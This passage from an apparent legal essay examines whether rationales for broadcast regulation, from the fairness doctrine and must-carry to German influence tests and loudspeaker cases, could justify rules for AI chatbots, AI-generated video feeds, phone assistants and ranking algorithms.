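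A bottleneck can also weaken, as cable's did when satellite television spread. Cablevision, a New York cable company, later asked the Supreme Court to reconsider must-carry, arguing that the law displaced programming its customers preferred (Cablevision 2010). The justices declined to hear the case.

### Why the internet got none of these rules

In 1996 Congress tried to extend indecency rules to the internet. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime, with up to two years in prison, to knowingly send indecent material to anyone under 18 or to display patently offensive material to them. The government defended the law by citing *Pacifica*, among other cases. Justice Stevens, who had written the *Pacifica* decision, also wrote the Supreme Court's opinion striking down these provisions in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

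Stevens found that the reasons for regulating broadcasting did not apply to the internet. No agency had supervised the internet as the FCC had supervised radio. Capacity was cheap and almost unlimited, and anyone with a phone line could become a "town crier". The internet was also less intrusive, since the trial court had found that users seldom came across content by accident and that warnings preceded almost all sexual images. He cited a 1989 decision on recorded sex messages by telephone, in which the justices had said that a caller has to dial a number, while a radio listener can be "taken by surprise".

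The bottleneck reason was not at issue, because Congress was restricting speakers rather than giving them access to the network. The trial court had also found that no single organisation could block a site from the web, which counted against that reason.

These findings describe an internet that people used by typing in addresses and following links, and some are now out of date. Judge Dalzell, one of the three trial judges, relied partly on a "relative parity among speakers", which is hard to find on platforms where a fifth of the users have nearly all the followers. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages, and noted that smartphones and streaming had made such material far easier for adolescents to reach than at the time of *Reno*. But that ruling depended on the material being obscene for minors,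 and the justices did not extend the broadcast test to the internet.

### Influence as a reason: Germany and Strasbourg

American judges justified special rules for broadcasting by how speakers get onto a channel or how its content reaches the audience. German law comes closer to treating influence over a large audience as a reason in itself for such rules. In its first broadcasting judgment, in 1961, the Federal Constitutional Court also pointed to scarce frequencies and the high cost of running a station. In 1981 it held that legislators must secure a variety of views in private broadcasting even if those limits disappear, because they could not rely on an open market to produce it.

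Later rulings rest on what the German court calls broadcasting's breadth, immediacy and suggestive power. The court explained these terms in a 2008 judgment on whether political parties may own shares in private broadcasters. Breadth means that broadcasting can influence large parts of the population, and immediacy means that it can deliver content quickly or even live. Suggestive power comes from combining words, sound and moving pictures, which makes a report seem authentic.

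Germany's 2020 media treaty presumes that a company dominates public opinion once its channels average 30 percent of television viewing over a year. This threshold is based on what people actually watch, unlike the American 39 percent cap.

The treaty also requires a licence for many live services that follow a schedule, but it exempts those with fewer than 20,000 simultaneous users on average over six months. Earlier rules exempted only services offered to fewer than 500 potential simultaneous users. In 2017 regulators told PietSmiet, a group of video game streamers, that its round-the-clock Twitch channel needed a licence, and the group took the channel down. The 20,000 limit exempts small streamers without anyone having to judge their content. A second exemption covers programmes that matter little for forming opinions, whatever their audience. A gaming stream with 50,000 viewers might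 qualify where a political one would not, but an official has to look at the programme to decide.

In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted, by nine votes to eight, that broadcasting's influence can justify special rules for it. British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio, even by campaign groups outside election periods. Animal Defenders wanted to show an advert about the treatment of primates, with a girl in chains in an animal's cage. The body that cleared adverts for broadcast did not object to the images but refused the advert because the group's aims were political.

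The majority accepted that Britain could stop wealthy groups from buying influence over public debate, an aim that *Buckley* rules out in the United States. The ban left newspapers, posters and the internet open to Animal Defenders. The majority also thought that a general rule could be better than judging each advert separately, which would leave room for arbitrary decisions. They accepted different treatment for broadcasting because its effect is immediate and powerful. They wrote that information on the internet does not have the same "synchronicity or impact" because people make choices when they use it. Some of the dissenters thought that the internet was already catching up with broadcasting.

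The British ban is still a content rule, because it applies only to political advertising. But officials enforcing it do not have to decide whether an advert is true or which side of the debate it helps.

### A chatbot, a feed and a phone assistant

AI-generated content can reach people through a chatbot they open to ask questions, an app with an endless feed of AI-generated videos, or an assistant built into the phone system most people in a country use.

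| Reason for special rules | Chatbot | Video feed | Phone assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce frequencies | No | No | No |
| Intrusion, and access by children | Weak for adults, stronger for small children | Strong | Strong when it speaks unprompted |
| Control of a bottleneck | Weak | Weak to moderate | Strong, but incomplete |
| Breadth, immediacy and suggestive power | Strong in total, though each user gets a different answer | Strong for hit videos | Strong in total |

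The scarcity argument fails for all three. Few companies can afford to train the best AI models, but their chatbots don't interfere with one another as radio signals do. The scarcity is economic, and Tornillo lost with that argument for newspapers, as Kennedy later rejected it for cable. The argument would be stronger if a government licensed a handful of AI companies and turned the rest away, because the licence holders would then owe their position to the state, as broadcasters did in *Red Lion*.

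Someone who types a question into a chatbot has taken a deliberate step, like a caller who dials a number. The answer may be a surprise, but the user started the exchange and can end it. Children are the harder case, because a four-year-old can talk to a voice chatbot, whereas the web of 1996 required some reading and typing. That might justify rules about what chatbots tell small children. But a chatbot company can give children and adults different answers if it knows which accounts belong to children, while a radio station had to broadcast the same programme to everyone listening. Judges would therefore have little reason to accept an indecency rule that applied to every chatbot user.

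A fairness duty for chatbots would conflict with *Tornillo* if courts treat the answers as the company's speech. Either way, the duty could lead companies to avoid politics. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections, although no law required its answers to be balanced.

The German criteria suit chatbots better than the American ones do. A popular chatbot reaches much of the population and answers immediately. The 2025 experiments with voters point to suggestive power, though researchers had told those chatbots to persuade. The licence threshold would not capture this influence, because it is based on how many people receive the same programme at the same time, and each chatbot answer has one reader. A legislature could use the total number of users instead. If it also required variety in the answers, as German law does in broadcasting, somebody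 would have to read the answers to check compliance.

A viewer of a video feed chooses to open the app, much as a listener chooses to switch on the radio, but an algorithm then picks each video. The trial court's finding in *Reno* that material rarely appears "unbidden" therefore does not describe a feed. Small children can also swipe through a feed before they can read.

*Pacifica* is a poor model for regulating a feed. Listeners who tuned in late missed the warning before Carlin's monologue, but a platform can keep a label on an AI video for as long as it plays. Leaking cable signals were also intrusive, yet the Court in *Playboy* preferred to let individual households block them. The intrusion argument therefore supports letting people block AI videos much more than it supports limiting how far those videos spread among people who want to see them.

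The feed's owner decides what appears there, but a creator it drops can post on another app that many of the same viewers already have on their phones. That makes the owner more like the *Miami Herald* than a cable company, and in *Moody* the justices likewise treated ordering a feed as an editorial choice.

European judges could be more receptive. Television got its suggestive power from moving pictures that seem authentic, and a realistic fake has the same quality. A feed usually lacks synchronicity, because neighbours see different videos, but a fake that reaches millions of people within a day comes close to a broadcast. A European government could use this to defend the million-viewer law's threshold, which singles out such videos. It would still have to show that pausing all of them, including the football clips, was proportionate.

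Suppose a phone maker lets only its own assistant answer the side button, read what is on the screen and act inside other apps. Users can install a rival, but they have to open it by hand each time, and it can do less. This isn't scarcity in the ordinary sense, because the company could let any assistant use the button.

This resembles cable more than either of the other services does. In 1992 cable subscribers could have put up an aerial and bought a switch, but most had not, and Congress gave weight to what people did in practice. The phone company's control is looser than a cable operator's was, since installing an app is easier than putting up an aerial. A government would need evidence that rival assistants fail because the phone company shuts them out rather than because people like them less. It would also have to drop the rule if the bottleneck went away.

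The equivalent of must-carry would be a duty to let users assign the button to any assistant and to give that assistant the same access to the phone. The duty could depend on how many phones run the system, so nobody would have to judge an assistant's answers. The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires the companies it covers to open some functions of their phone systems to competitors.

An assistant can also be a bottleneck through what it leaves out, because people who ask it for the news and never visit a website won't see the outlets it omits. A legislature might want to require it to mention a range of outlets, as cable companies had to carry local stations. But Kennedy's reasoning depended partly on cable companies passing on other people's programmes unedited, so that viewers were unlikely to mistake a station's views for the cable company's own. An assistant writes a single answer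 from many sources, so requiring it to include an outlet changes what it says. Whoever enforced the duty would also have to decide which outlets count as news and whether the answer had treated them fairly, much as the FCC once did with WGCB.

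## What broadcast rules did to speech

The rule that entitled Fred Cook to a reply on WGCB was part of the fairness doctrine, which the FCC enforced from 1949 to 1987. The doctrine applied to broadcasters because of their reach, but it imposed duties about content. Because it lasted for decades and researchers could study what happened when it ended, it is the best-documented test of the premise that reach rules suppress less lawful speech than content rules do.

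### How the fairness doctrine worked

The fairness doctrine required stations to cover important controversial issues in their own communities and to air opposing views on them, according to the FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985). The issues went well beyond elections. Ruane's *Fairness Doctrine* (2011) gives the construction of a nuclear plant and workers' rights as examples. From 1971, stations also had to report to the FCC on how they were addressing local concerns, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Fairness Doctrine*.

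A station didn't have to balance each programme. It could answer a one-sided documentary with a discussion some weeks later, and it could choose who spoke for the other side or have its own staff do it. Few people could claim airtime for themselves, mainly those whom a broadcast had attacked personally, like Cook, and candidates whom a station's editorial had opposed.

The FCC relied on listeners' complaints instead of monitoring programmes, and it expected listeners to write to the station first. A complaint had to show that the station's programming as a whole had neglected one side, and few listeners had heard enough of it to prove that. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) lists this difficulty among the reasons complaints failed. It also describes how organised groups informally pressed stations for airtime. A station that wanted to avoid trouble at licence renewal had good reason to settle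 with them.

### Why the FCC gave it up

In 1974 the FCC still believed that the fairness doctrine brought more views to the public. In 1985, after receiving formal comments from more than a hundred parties and hearing two days of testimony, it concluded that the doctrine "actually inhibits the presentation of controversial issues". It also thought that the growing number of media outlets had made the doctrine unnecessary.

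The deterrent is financial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-hour debate about a proposed power plant earns a station $400 more than music would. The debate has a one in five chance of drawing a complaint, which would cost the station $1,500 in legal fees and a half hour of free airtime worth $1,000. The expected cost of $500 exceeds the extra $400, so the station plays music. Ignoring the power plant altogether would break the station's first obligation, to cover important issues, but the FCC rarely enforced that obligation. One exception came in 1976, when it acted against a West Virginia station that had ignored strip mining.

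Much of the evidence on the fairness doctrine came from broadcasters, who wanted it abolished and described programmes they had dropped because of it. Their testimony can show that the doctrine deterred some programmes, but not whether it deterred more speech than it produced, since nobody recorded which replies stations aired only because they had to.

The finding still mattered legally. In *Red Lion* the Supreme Court had called the fear of deterrence speculative, but it had promised to reconsider if experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage, and it repeated that promise in 1984. The FCC nevertheless left the doctrine in place in 1985, because Congress might have written it into law in 1959 and was considering bills to repeal it.

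A dispute in Syracuse, New York, led to the end of the fairness doctrine. The television station WTVH had carried adverts in favour of a nuclear power plant, and a local peace group complained that it had neglected the other side. The FCC agreed with the group in 1984, but the D.C. Circuit later told the FCC to answer the station's argument that the doctrine was unconstitutional. Congress passed a bill in 1987 to make the doctrine a statute, but President Reagan vetoed it, and the FCC abolished the doctrine that August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the repeal in 1989. It deferred to the FCC's view that the doctrine did not serve the public interest (Magarian 2012) and did not decide the constitutional question.

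### The growth of talk radio

Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, treat the doctrine's repeal in 1987 as an experiment. They describe the duty to give opponents free airtime as a tax on controversial speech. News and talk programming should have declined after the repeal if the doctrine had pushed stations to inform the public, and grown if the tax had deterred them from airing controversy.

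Hazlett and Sosa compared the formats of American radio stations before and after the repeal. They found that the share of AM stations with a news, talk or public affairs format rose from about 7 percent in 1987 to about 28 percent in 1995. The increase on FM was much smaller.

Radio was changing in other ways at the same time. Music had been moving to FM, which sounds better, since the 1970s, and AM stations that could no longer compete for music listeners needed something else to broadcast. Talk suited them because speech sounds nearly as good on AM. Satellites let one host supply hundreds of stations cheaply. Rush Limbaugh's programme went national in August 1988, a year after the repeal, and stations could carry it in exchange for advertising time instead of a fee.

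The format data cannot fully separate these explanations. The FCC freed every station on the same day, so no stations remained under the doctrine for comparison. Comparing AM with FM doesn't help either, because the doctrine had covered both, and music's move to FM would also explain faster growth on AM. The timing partly supports Hazlett and Sosa, since FM had been drawing away music listeners for more than a decade without a comparable boom in talk. But satellite syndication took off almost exactly when the doctrine ended. The two causes may also have worked together. Under the doctrine, each station that carried Limbaugh would have had to find airtime for his opponents, which would have made a cheap programme expensive.

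The FCC kept the fairness doctrine's rules on personal attacks and political editorials until 2000, when, as Magarian recounts, a court ordered it to abolish them. Talk radio therefore grew through the 1990s while a station that aired an attack on someone's honesty could still, on paper, have to give that person free airtime to reply. If having to give away airtime had been the main restraint on hosts, these rules should have kept holding them back. Perhaps owners took the 1987 repeal of the doctrine as a sign that the FCC would no longer pursue them, in which case the prospect of a proceeding had deterred them more than the replies.

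A count of formats also doesn't measure the range of opinion. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded in 2007 that conservatives dominated talk radio. A listener in 1995 could hear far more political argument than in 1987, but often only one side of it on any given station. The fairness doctrine probably suppressed some political talk, though how much is unknown. Its supporters would add that it mostly suppressed the kind of talk it was meant to balance.

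### Complaints as a political weapon

While the fairness doctrine was in force, political parties learned to use it against stations they disliked. After it ended, stations aired more talk radio.

Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under President Kennedy, described a Democratic strategy to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. Gattuso (2007) reproduces his account in *Back to Muzak?*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed reviving the fairness doctrine. Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, investigated the campaign in the 1970s and connected it to Cook. The Democratic National Committee had bought tens of thousands of copies of Cook's book on Goldwater and was encouraging supporters to demand airtime. By the organisers' count, stations gave them more than 1,600 hours. The Supreme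 Court's opinion in *Red Lion* does not mention any of this.

Republicans targeted the licences themselves. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, a White House tape recorded President Nixon predicting "damnable, damnable problems" for the paper because its parent company owned television stations and would have to renew their licences. Within months, challengers who included associates of Nixon contested the company's two Florida licences, but it kept both.

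Defenders of the doctrine cite WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that had promoted segregation and kept civil rights leaders off the air. The United Church of Christ and Black residents of the city contested its licence, partly because of its one-sided coverage, and in 1969 a federal appeals court overturned the renewal. WLBT had excluded the views of a large part of its audience, and neither the market nor the FCC had corrected this.

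A second example is the FCC's 1967 ruling that stations carrying cigarette adverts also had to broadcast messages about the dangers of smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell while these messages ran. It began to rise again after Congress banned the adverts from 1971, which also ended the duty to carry the messages. Other health news reached smokers in the same years, so the messages may not explain all of the fall. Still, unlike the ban, the duty added speech, and it was easy to administer because an official could recognise a cigarette advert without judging anyone's politics.

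### What a growing owner does to the news

After 1987, stations that carried talk were free to choose their own politics, and a company that bought many stations could choose for all of them. Leaving reach unlimited can therefore reduce speech too, if the new owner drops programmes that the previous owner made.

The best evidence comes from Martin and McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019), a study of the Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large station owner with a reputation for conservative commentary. Sinclair bought a group of local stations in 2017. Martin and McCrain used transcripts and viewing figures from more than 700 stations to compare changes at the purchased stations with changes at rival stations in the same cities. Rivals cover the same local events, so a difference that appears after the purchase most likely comes from the new owner.

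The share of airtime spent on national politics at the purchased stations rose by about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter, mostly displacing local politics. The stations' language also moved to the right, by about one standard deviation on a scale based on phrases that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. Viewing fell slightly, which suggests that audiences had not asked for the change, but a chain saves money by making one national segment for dozens of stations. Residents could lose coverage of local matters such as the school board without any authority censoring it.

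Consolidation can also add variety. Berry and Waldfogel (2001) studied the wave of radio mergers that followed when ownership limits were relaxed in 1996. Fewer new stations entered the market, but the number of formats rose relative to the number of stations. An owner with four stations in one city has little reason to run the same format on all of them. The study counted formats such as country and oldies, so it offers little evidence about political opinion. Together, the two studies suggest that buying several stations in one city and buying one station in each of many cities can have opposite effects.

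The Sinclair study gives more reason to worry about particular owners than to set a particular limit on size. The 39 percent cap, which the FCC has now voted to repeal, did not prevent the 2017 purchase. A cap low enough to stop Sinclair would also have stopped another owner of the same size, who might have hired more local reporters.

### Equal time for talk shows

Two content duties for broadcasters outlived the fairness doctrine, and Brendan Carr, who became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, has used both.

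The equal-time rule in section 315 of the Communications Act requires a station that lets one candidate appear to offer opponents comparable time and placement. In 1959, Congress exempted genuine news programmes, including news interviews. The FCC came to read the interview exemption broadly enough to cover *The Tonight Show* and Howard Stern's old radio show, according to *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026).

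In January 2026 the FCC's Media Bureau told television stations to stop assuming that talk shows qualify for the news exemption from the equal-time rule. A 2006 decision had exempted Jay Leno's interviews, but the notice from the FCC (2026) limits that decision to his show. The Media Bureau added that it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify, and that a show with partisan motives could not. To apply this test, an official has to work out why a producer invited a guest. Talk radio comes under the same statute, but the notice gave radio stations no such warning.

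In February Carr confirmed that the FCC had opened an enforcement action over ABC's talk show *The View* (Fortune, 2026). The show had interviewed James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. ABC replied that the FCC had already ruled in 2002 that *The View* was exempt. According to Noveck's *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (2026), the public had sent in more than 77,000 comments by July, most of them supporting the show.

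*The View* cut back on booking political candidates before the FCC had made any formal demand. Tani (2026) found, in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, that the programme had hosted no candidates in competitive midterm races since the inquiry began. Its staff turned down two congressional candidates from New York, citing the inquiry among other reasons, though a person at the network said that local candidates would have been unusual guests anyway. Winslow reports in *FCC Asks for Public Comments* that Stephen Colbert said CBS had told him not to air an interview with Talarico, and that CBS denied it.

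The FCC identified the same incentive in 1985. A station doesn't have to interview candidates, but once it interviews one, it must offer airtime to every opponent, so the easiest way to comply is to invite none. Congress wrote the rule to give candidates fair access to television, but voters who watched *The View* in 2026 saw fewer candidates.

Some of the speech moved to outlets the rules did not cover. Jimmy Kimmel's interview with Talarico went on YouTube instead of ABC, according to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), and the equal-time rule does not apply there. When a rule depends on the channel, speakers can switch to one it doesn't cover, which reduces the burden on expression. It also means that the rule treats the same interview differently depending on where it appears.

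### News distortion and the ABC licences

The second surviving duty is the FCC's policy against news distortion. In a court filing, the FCC (2026) describes a narrow test. The distortion must be deliberate and concern a significant event. The complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from management, and the station's licensee must have taken part or acquiesced.

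Few complaints could pass that test, but even one that fails can put pressure on a broadcaster. In January 2025 Carr's FCC revived a complaint that his predecessor had dismissed days earlier, about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's parent company was then seeking approval for its sale to Skydance. The FCC approved the sale in July after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to look into complaints of bias.

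In November 2025, seven former FCC chairs and commissioners, five of them Republicans, and several former senior staff asked the agency to abolish its news distortion policy, according to Protect Democracy's *The FCC's News Distortion Policy should be rescinded* (2025). Their *News Distortion Petition for Special Relief* (2025) argues that the FCC has no authority to police bias and should act only against broadcast hoaxes, under a separate, very narrow rule. Carr answered "How about no," according to TheWrap's *7 Former FCC Commissioners Want 'News Distortion Policy' Rescinded*. The petitioners asked the D.C. Circuit in April 2026 to force a decision. The FCC then told the court that its staff had dismissed the petition in an unpublished letter. Gomez (2026) objected in *Statement of Commissioner Gomez on Media Bureau Summary Dismissal*.

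The most serious threat came in April 2026, when the FCC ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early for new licences. The order used neither duty directly. It came a day after President Trump objected to remarks by Kimmel, and it allowed 30 days for applications that normally take months, according to ABC's complaint (2026). The FCC had not used this power for more than half a century, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). The FCC's official reason was that diversity programmes at Disney, ABC's owner, might amount to unlawful discrimination. It told the court that an injunction would hobble its investigation, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*.

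On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the review. She found that ABC and Disney were likely to prove that the FCC had retaliated against them for programming the administration disliked (Lindsay, *Judge Halts ABC Early License Renewal Order*, 2026). She counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and held that early renewal proceedings were enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness". She called it "not a close case" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Federal judge blocks FCC from threatening ABC*, 2026).

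The injunction is preliminary, and it leaves the equal-time rule and the news distortion policy in force. It bars the FCC from punishing a broadcaster for its views. Such punishment is easier to prove when the president has posted his reasons online. A commission that said less in public could ask the same stations the same questions and leave much less evidence.

ABC could also afford to fight. KCBS, a San Francisco radio station that came under FCC scrutiny after it reported the location of immigration agents in 2025, demoted an anchor and steered its reporters away from political stories, according to Tani. Commissioner Gomez told him that broadcasters across the country had asked her what they could safely say. Pressure can also lead broadcasters to air material they would have left out. NPR reports that, according to ABC's lawyers, the network streamed a presidential address in July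 only because of the FCC.

The neutral trigger of all these rules gave broadcasters little protection, because the duties depended on judgements about fairness, motive or the public interest, and the agency making those judgements also controlled the licences. Cable's must-carry duty did not depend on anyone's opinion, and the Supreme Court could check how few cable systems had dropped programmes to comply. No such count exists for the fairness doctrine, because when a station decided against a debate on a power plant, there was no dropped programme to count.

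A fairness duty for chatbots could have a similar effect, but companies' logs would record when a chatbot declined a question. If the law required companies to publish how often their chatbots refused political questions before and after it took effect, researchers could measure that part of the deterrent, which Hazlett and Sosa could only infer from radio formats.

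## Rules on loudspeakers and ranking algorithms

People who defend numerical limits on how far posts spread often compare them to limits on loudspeaker volume. A police officer can enforce a volume limit with a sound meter, without listening to the words, whereas the FCC had to judge what stations said to enforce the fairness doctrine. The Supreme Court decided three cases about loudspeakers between 1948 and 1989.

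### Sound trucks and rock concerts

Lockport, New York, banned loudspeakers in public places but let its chief of police permit them for news, sport and matters of public concern. A Jehovah's Witnesses minister got a permit to amplify his Sunday lectures in a park with loudspeakers on top of his car. When the permit ran out, the chief refused to issue another because people had complained. The minister used the loudspeakers four more times, and a court fined him and sentenced him to jail.

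In *Saia v. New York* (1948), the Supreme Court reversed Saia's convictions by five votes to four. Justice Douglas objected that the ordinance set no standards for the police chief's decisions, so a chief who disliked a speaker's ideas could claim to dislike the noise. He added that a city could still limit decibels, hours and places. Justice Jackson, dissenting, asked why a city that may limit decibels may not set the limit at zero in some places. Saia had used his loudspeaker in a park with picnic tables and a children's wading pool.

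Less than eight months later, in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the Court upheld a conviction in Trenton, New Jersey. Kovacs had played music and spoken from a sound truck near the municipal building, apparently about a labour dispute. The five justices in the majority did not agree on what Trenton had banned. Justice Reed, writing for three of them, read the ordinance as covering only trucks that made "loud and raucous noises", and thought a citywide ban on all amplification would probably be unconstitutional. Justices Frankfurter and Jackson would have let a city ban sound trucks altogether. In *Buckley*, the Court described *Kovacs* as a case about decibels, a reading that only three of the nine justices had held.

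Reed's main reason was that a person can refuse a leaflet but is "practically helpless" to escape a loudspeaker, whether at home or on the street.

Justice Black, writing for three of the four dissenters, pointed out that nobody at the trial had offered evidence that the truck was loud. He also argued that a law hampering one means of communication gives more influence to the owners of the others. Newspapers, radio stations and film studios belonged to a few people, who had their favourites among candidates, while a loudspeaker let someone without much money reach a crowd.

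The third case concerned the annual concerts that a group called Rock Against Racism held at a bandshell in Central Park. The noise carried to the Sheep Meadow, which New York City had set aside for quiet recreation, and to nearby apartments. At one concert the police cut the power, and the crowd turned hostile. The city rejected a fixed decibel limit because the same level affects listeners differently depending on air temperature, foliage and the size of the crowd. Instead, it required every performer to use the city's sound equipment and technician.

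Justice Kennedy (1989), in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, upheld this rule for the majority. The city wanted to control noise and make sure audiences could hear, and neither aim depended on the message. A lower court had faulted the city for not choosing the least intrusive method. Kennedy answered that a content-neutral rule on the time, place or manner of speech need not be the least restrictive option, as long as the government would achieve its aim less effectively without it. Justice Marshall warned in dissent that this reasoning could justify a ban on handing out leaflets, since a ban is the most effective way to prevent litter.

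Together, the cases let a government limit the volume, hours and place of amplified speech if the limit ignores the message, doesn't let officials choose freely among speakers, passes intermediate scrutiny and leaves speakers ample other ways to communicate. Kennedy also wrote that it was "of no consequence" that the volume limit might somewhat reduce the group's potential audience, because nobody had shown that its other ways of communicating were inadequate. That sentence is very useful to supporters of reach rules, though *Buckley* had condemned spending caps partly because they reduced the size of the audience.

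The facts of *Ward* reconcile the two decisions. New York's policy required enough sound to reach everyone in the concert ground, so the rule mainly cut off people in the Sheep Meadow and the apartments, who had not come to hear the music. A cap on spending or views cuts off people who would have been glad to listen.

### What a feed has in common with a loudspeaker

A recommendation algorithm, like a loudspeaker, carries a message much further than a person could alone. But the person speaking controls the loudspeaker, while the platform decides which posts its algorithm promotes. A screen also shows only a few posts at a time, so promoting one pushes others down, whereas the noise from several loudspeakers adds up. A regulator therefore cannot reduce the reach of every post at once, as a city can lower the volume of every loudspeaker, unless people spend less time on the platform.

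A law about ranking is therefore more like control over a concert's sound mix, the balance between instruments and voices, than control over its volume. Kennedy upheld New York's rule partly because the city's technician left the mix to the performers. He warned that a government imposing its own idea of a good mix would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

Black's argument about who keeps a voice also applies to feeds. If a legislature abolished recommendations, people would see posts mostly from accounts they already followed. Large accounts would keep their audiences, while newcomers would lose their easiest way to find one. The law would probably slow the spread of AI-generated misinformation, which tends to come from newer accounts with fewer followers, but it would slow accurate posts from new accounts in the same way.

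### Amplified compared with what?

The loudspeaker cases had an obvious baseline: with the loudspeaker off, the unaided human voice remained. Frankfurter relied on this baseline when he denied sound trucks the rights given to natural speech. Online, there are at least three possible baselines.

In a chronological feed, users see every post from the accounts they follow, newest first. In a random sample, every post on the platform is equally likely to appear. Under bare hosting, the platform stores a post but shows it only to people who go to the author's page. Suppose a creator with 10,000 followers posts a video that 50,000 people see, and a celebrity with 5 million followers posts one that 800,000 people see. Suppose also that 20% of an account's followers would see a post in a chronological feed, 2% would visit the author's page, and a random sample would give every post 100 viewers.

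| Baseline | Small creator's video | Celebrity's video |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 2,000 viewers expected; amplified 25 times | 1 million expected; reduced by a fifth |
| Bare hosting | 200 expected; amplified 250 times | 100,000 expected; amplified 8 times |
| Random sample | 100 expected; amplified 500 times | 100 expected; amplified 8,000 times |

A regulator who used the chronological baseline would conclude that the platform had suppressed the celebrity's video, but with a random sample would find that the platform had amplified it far more than the other video.

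None of the three baselines is neutral. A chronological feed favors whoever posts most often, which generative AI makes easy. It also depends on whom people follow, and platforms influence that by suggesting accounts. Random sampling favors volume even more directly, because someone who uploads a thousand videos gets a thousand chances to appear. If the baseline is bare hosting, almost everything counts as amplification, including a search result the user asked for.

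In her Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Daphne Keller measures amplification against a baseline of basic hosting or transmission. The term therefore covers search results and feeds, and also posts that users forward to each other on WhatsApp without any algorithm. She concedes that its limits are unclear, since even putting a post in the middle of the screen amplifies it compared with one at the bottom.

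Researchers can still measure amplification if they choose one baseline and state it. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological one. Huszár and colleagues used this group as a control in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022). They took the share of users with ranked feeds who saw a given set of politicians' posts, divided it by the share of the control group who saw them, and subtracted one. A result of 100 percent means ranking doubled the posts' reach. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, the figures were 167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals.

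Random assignment is a strength of the method, but ranking still affected the control group on Twitter, because its members saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to retweet. The study also compared ranking with only one alternative, and it showed what the algorithm did but not why. A law that banned amplification above some percentage would need a permanent control group on every platform, and a platform could change the result by changing what that group saw.

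Guess and colleagues (2023) switched a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. A compulsory chronological feed could therefore increase exposure to falsehood.

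Keller considers a law that eliminates all amplification "extreme" and especially open to First Amendment objections. Ranking helps people find information, artists and goods as well as conspiracy theories, and such a law would end all of that. A large platform also has to choose what to show first. Keller thinks laws based on privacy or competition are more promising. California has since passed a law that limits the use of personal data in ranking, although its stated purpose is to protect children's mental health.

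### Curation as expression

Platforms can challenge laws about ranking as violations of their own free speech, relying mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 in response to complaints that large platforms silenced conservatives. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block both laws.

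Justice Kagan compared a feed to a newspaper's opinion pages. An editor who chooses and arranges other people's articles creates something of her own, even if she publishes most of what she receives. A platform does the same when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to remove, label or push down. Texas said it wanted a better balance of views on the platforms. Kagan replied that a government may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of balance, the same argument the Court had used to strike down the spending caps in *Buckley*.

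The Supreme Court struck down neither law and sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to block a law in general instead of only as it applies to particular companies. To win one, a challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The lower courts had considered only the main feeds of the biggest platforms, although the laws might also cover private messages or payment apps.

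The feeds before the Court applied content standards, and Kagan wrote in a footnote that the decision did not deal with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". It is less clear that a feed expresses anything if the company has no view about what people should see and only shows each person more of what they clicked on.

Justice Barrett joined the majority but raised the same doubt and extended it to artificial intelligence. She imagined a company that tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful. She suggested it is uncertain whether a human being with free speech rights has then made an expressive choice about any particular post. But people at the company chose to remove hateful posts, and an editor who gives an assistant general instructions keeps her rights over the result. The answer probably depends largely on how specific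 the instructions are and whether anyone checks the tool's work.

### California's law on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 976, raises the question that Kagan left open. It prohibits "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. With some exceptions, the term covers any feed that selects or ranks media from other users based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, and no one has to show that the feed causes addiction. A teenager can still search for a video or see posts from accounts she follows.

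This is a reach rule because it applies to how posts spread, regardless of their content. It does not cap anyone's audience. It might increase the audience of the most popular posts, since a platform that can't personalise could show every teenager the same list of them.

NetChoice sued again. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (September 2025), Judge Nelson wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel and considered each part of the law separately.

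| Provision | What platforms must do | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised feeds | Get a parent's consent before using a minor's data to choose posts | Stays in force | Too little evidence about how the feeds work |
| Like counts | Hide the number of likes and shares in minors' feeds by default | Blocked | Content-based, and milder measures exist |
| Private accounts | By default, show a minor's posts only to connected users | Stays in force | Content-neutral and passes intermediate scrutiny |
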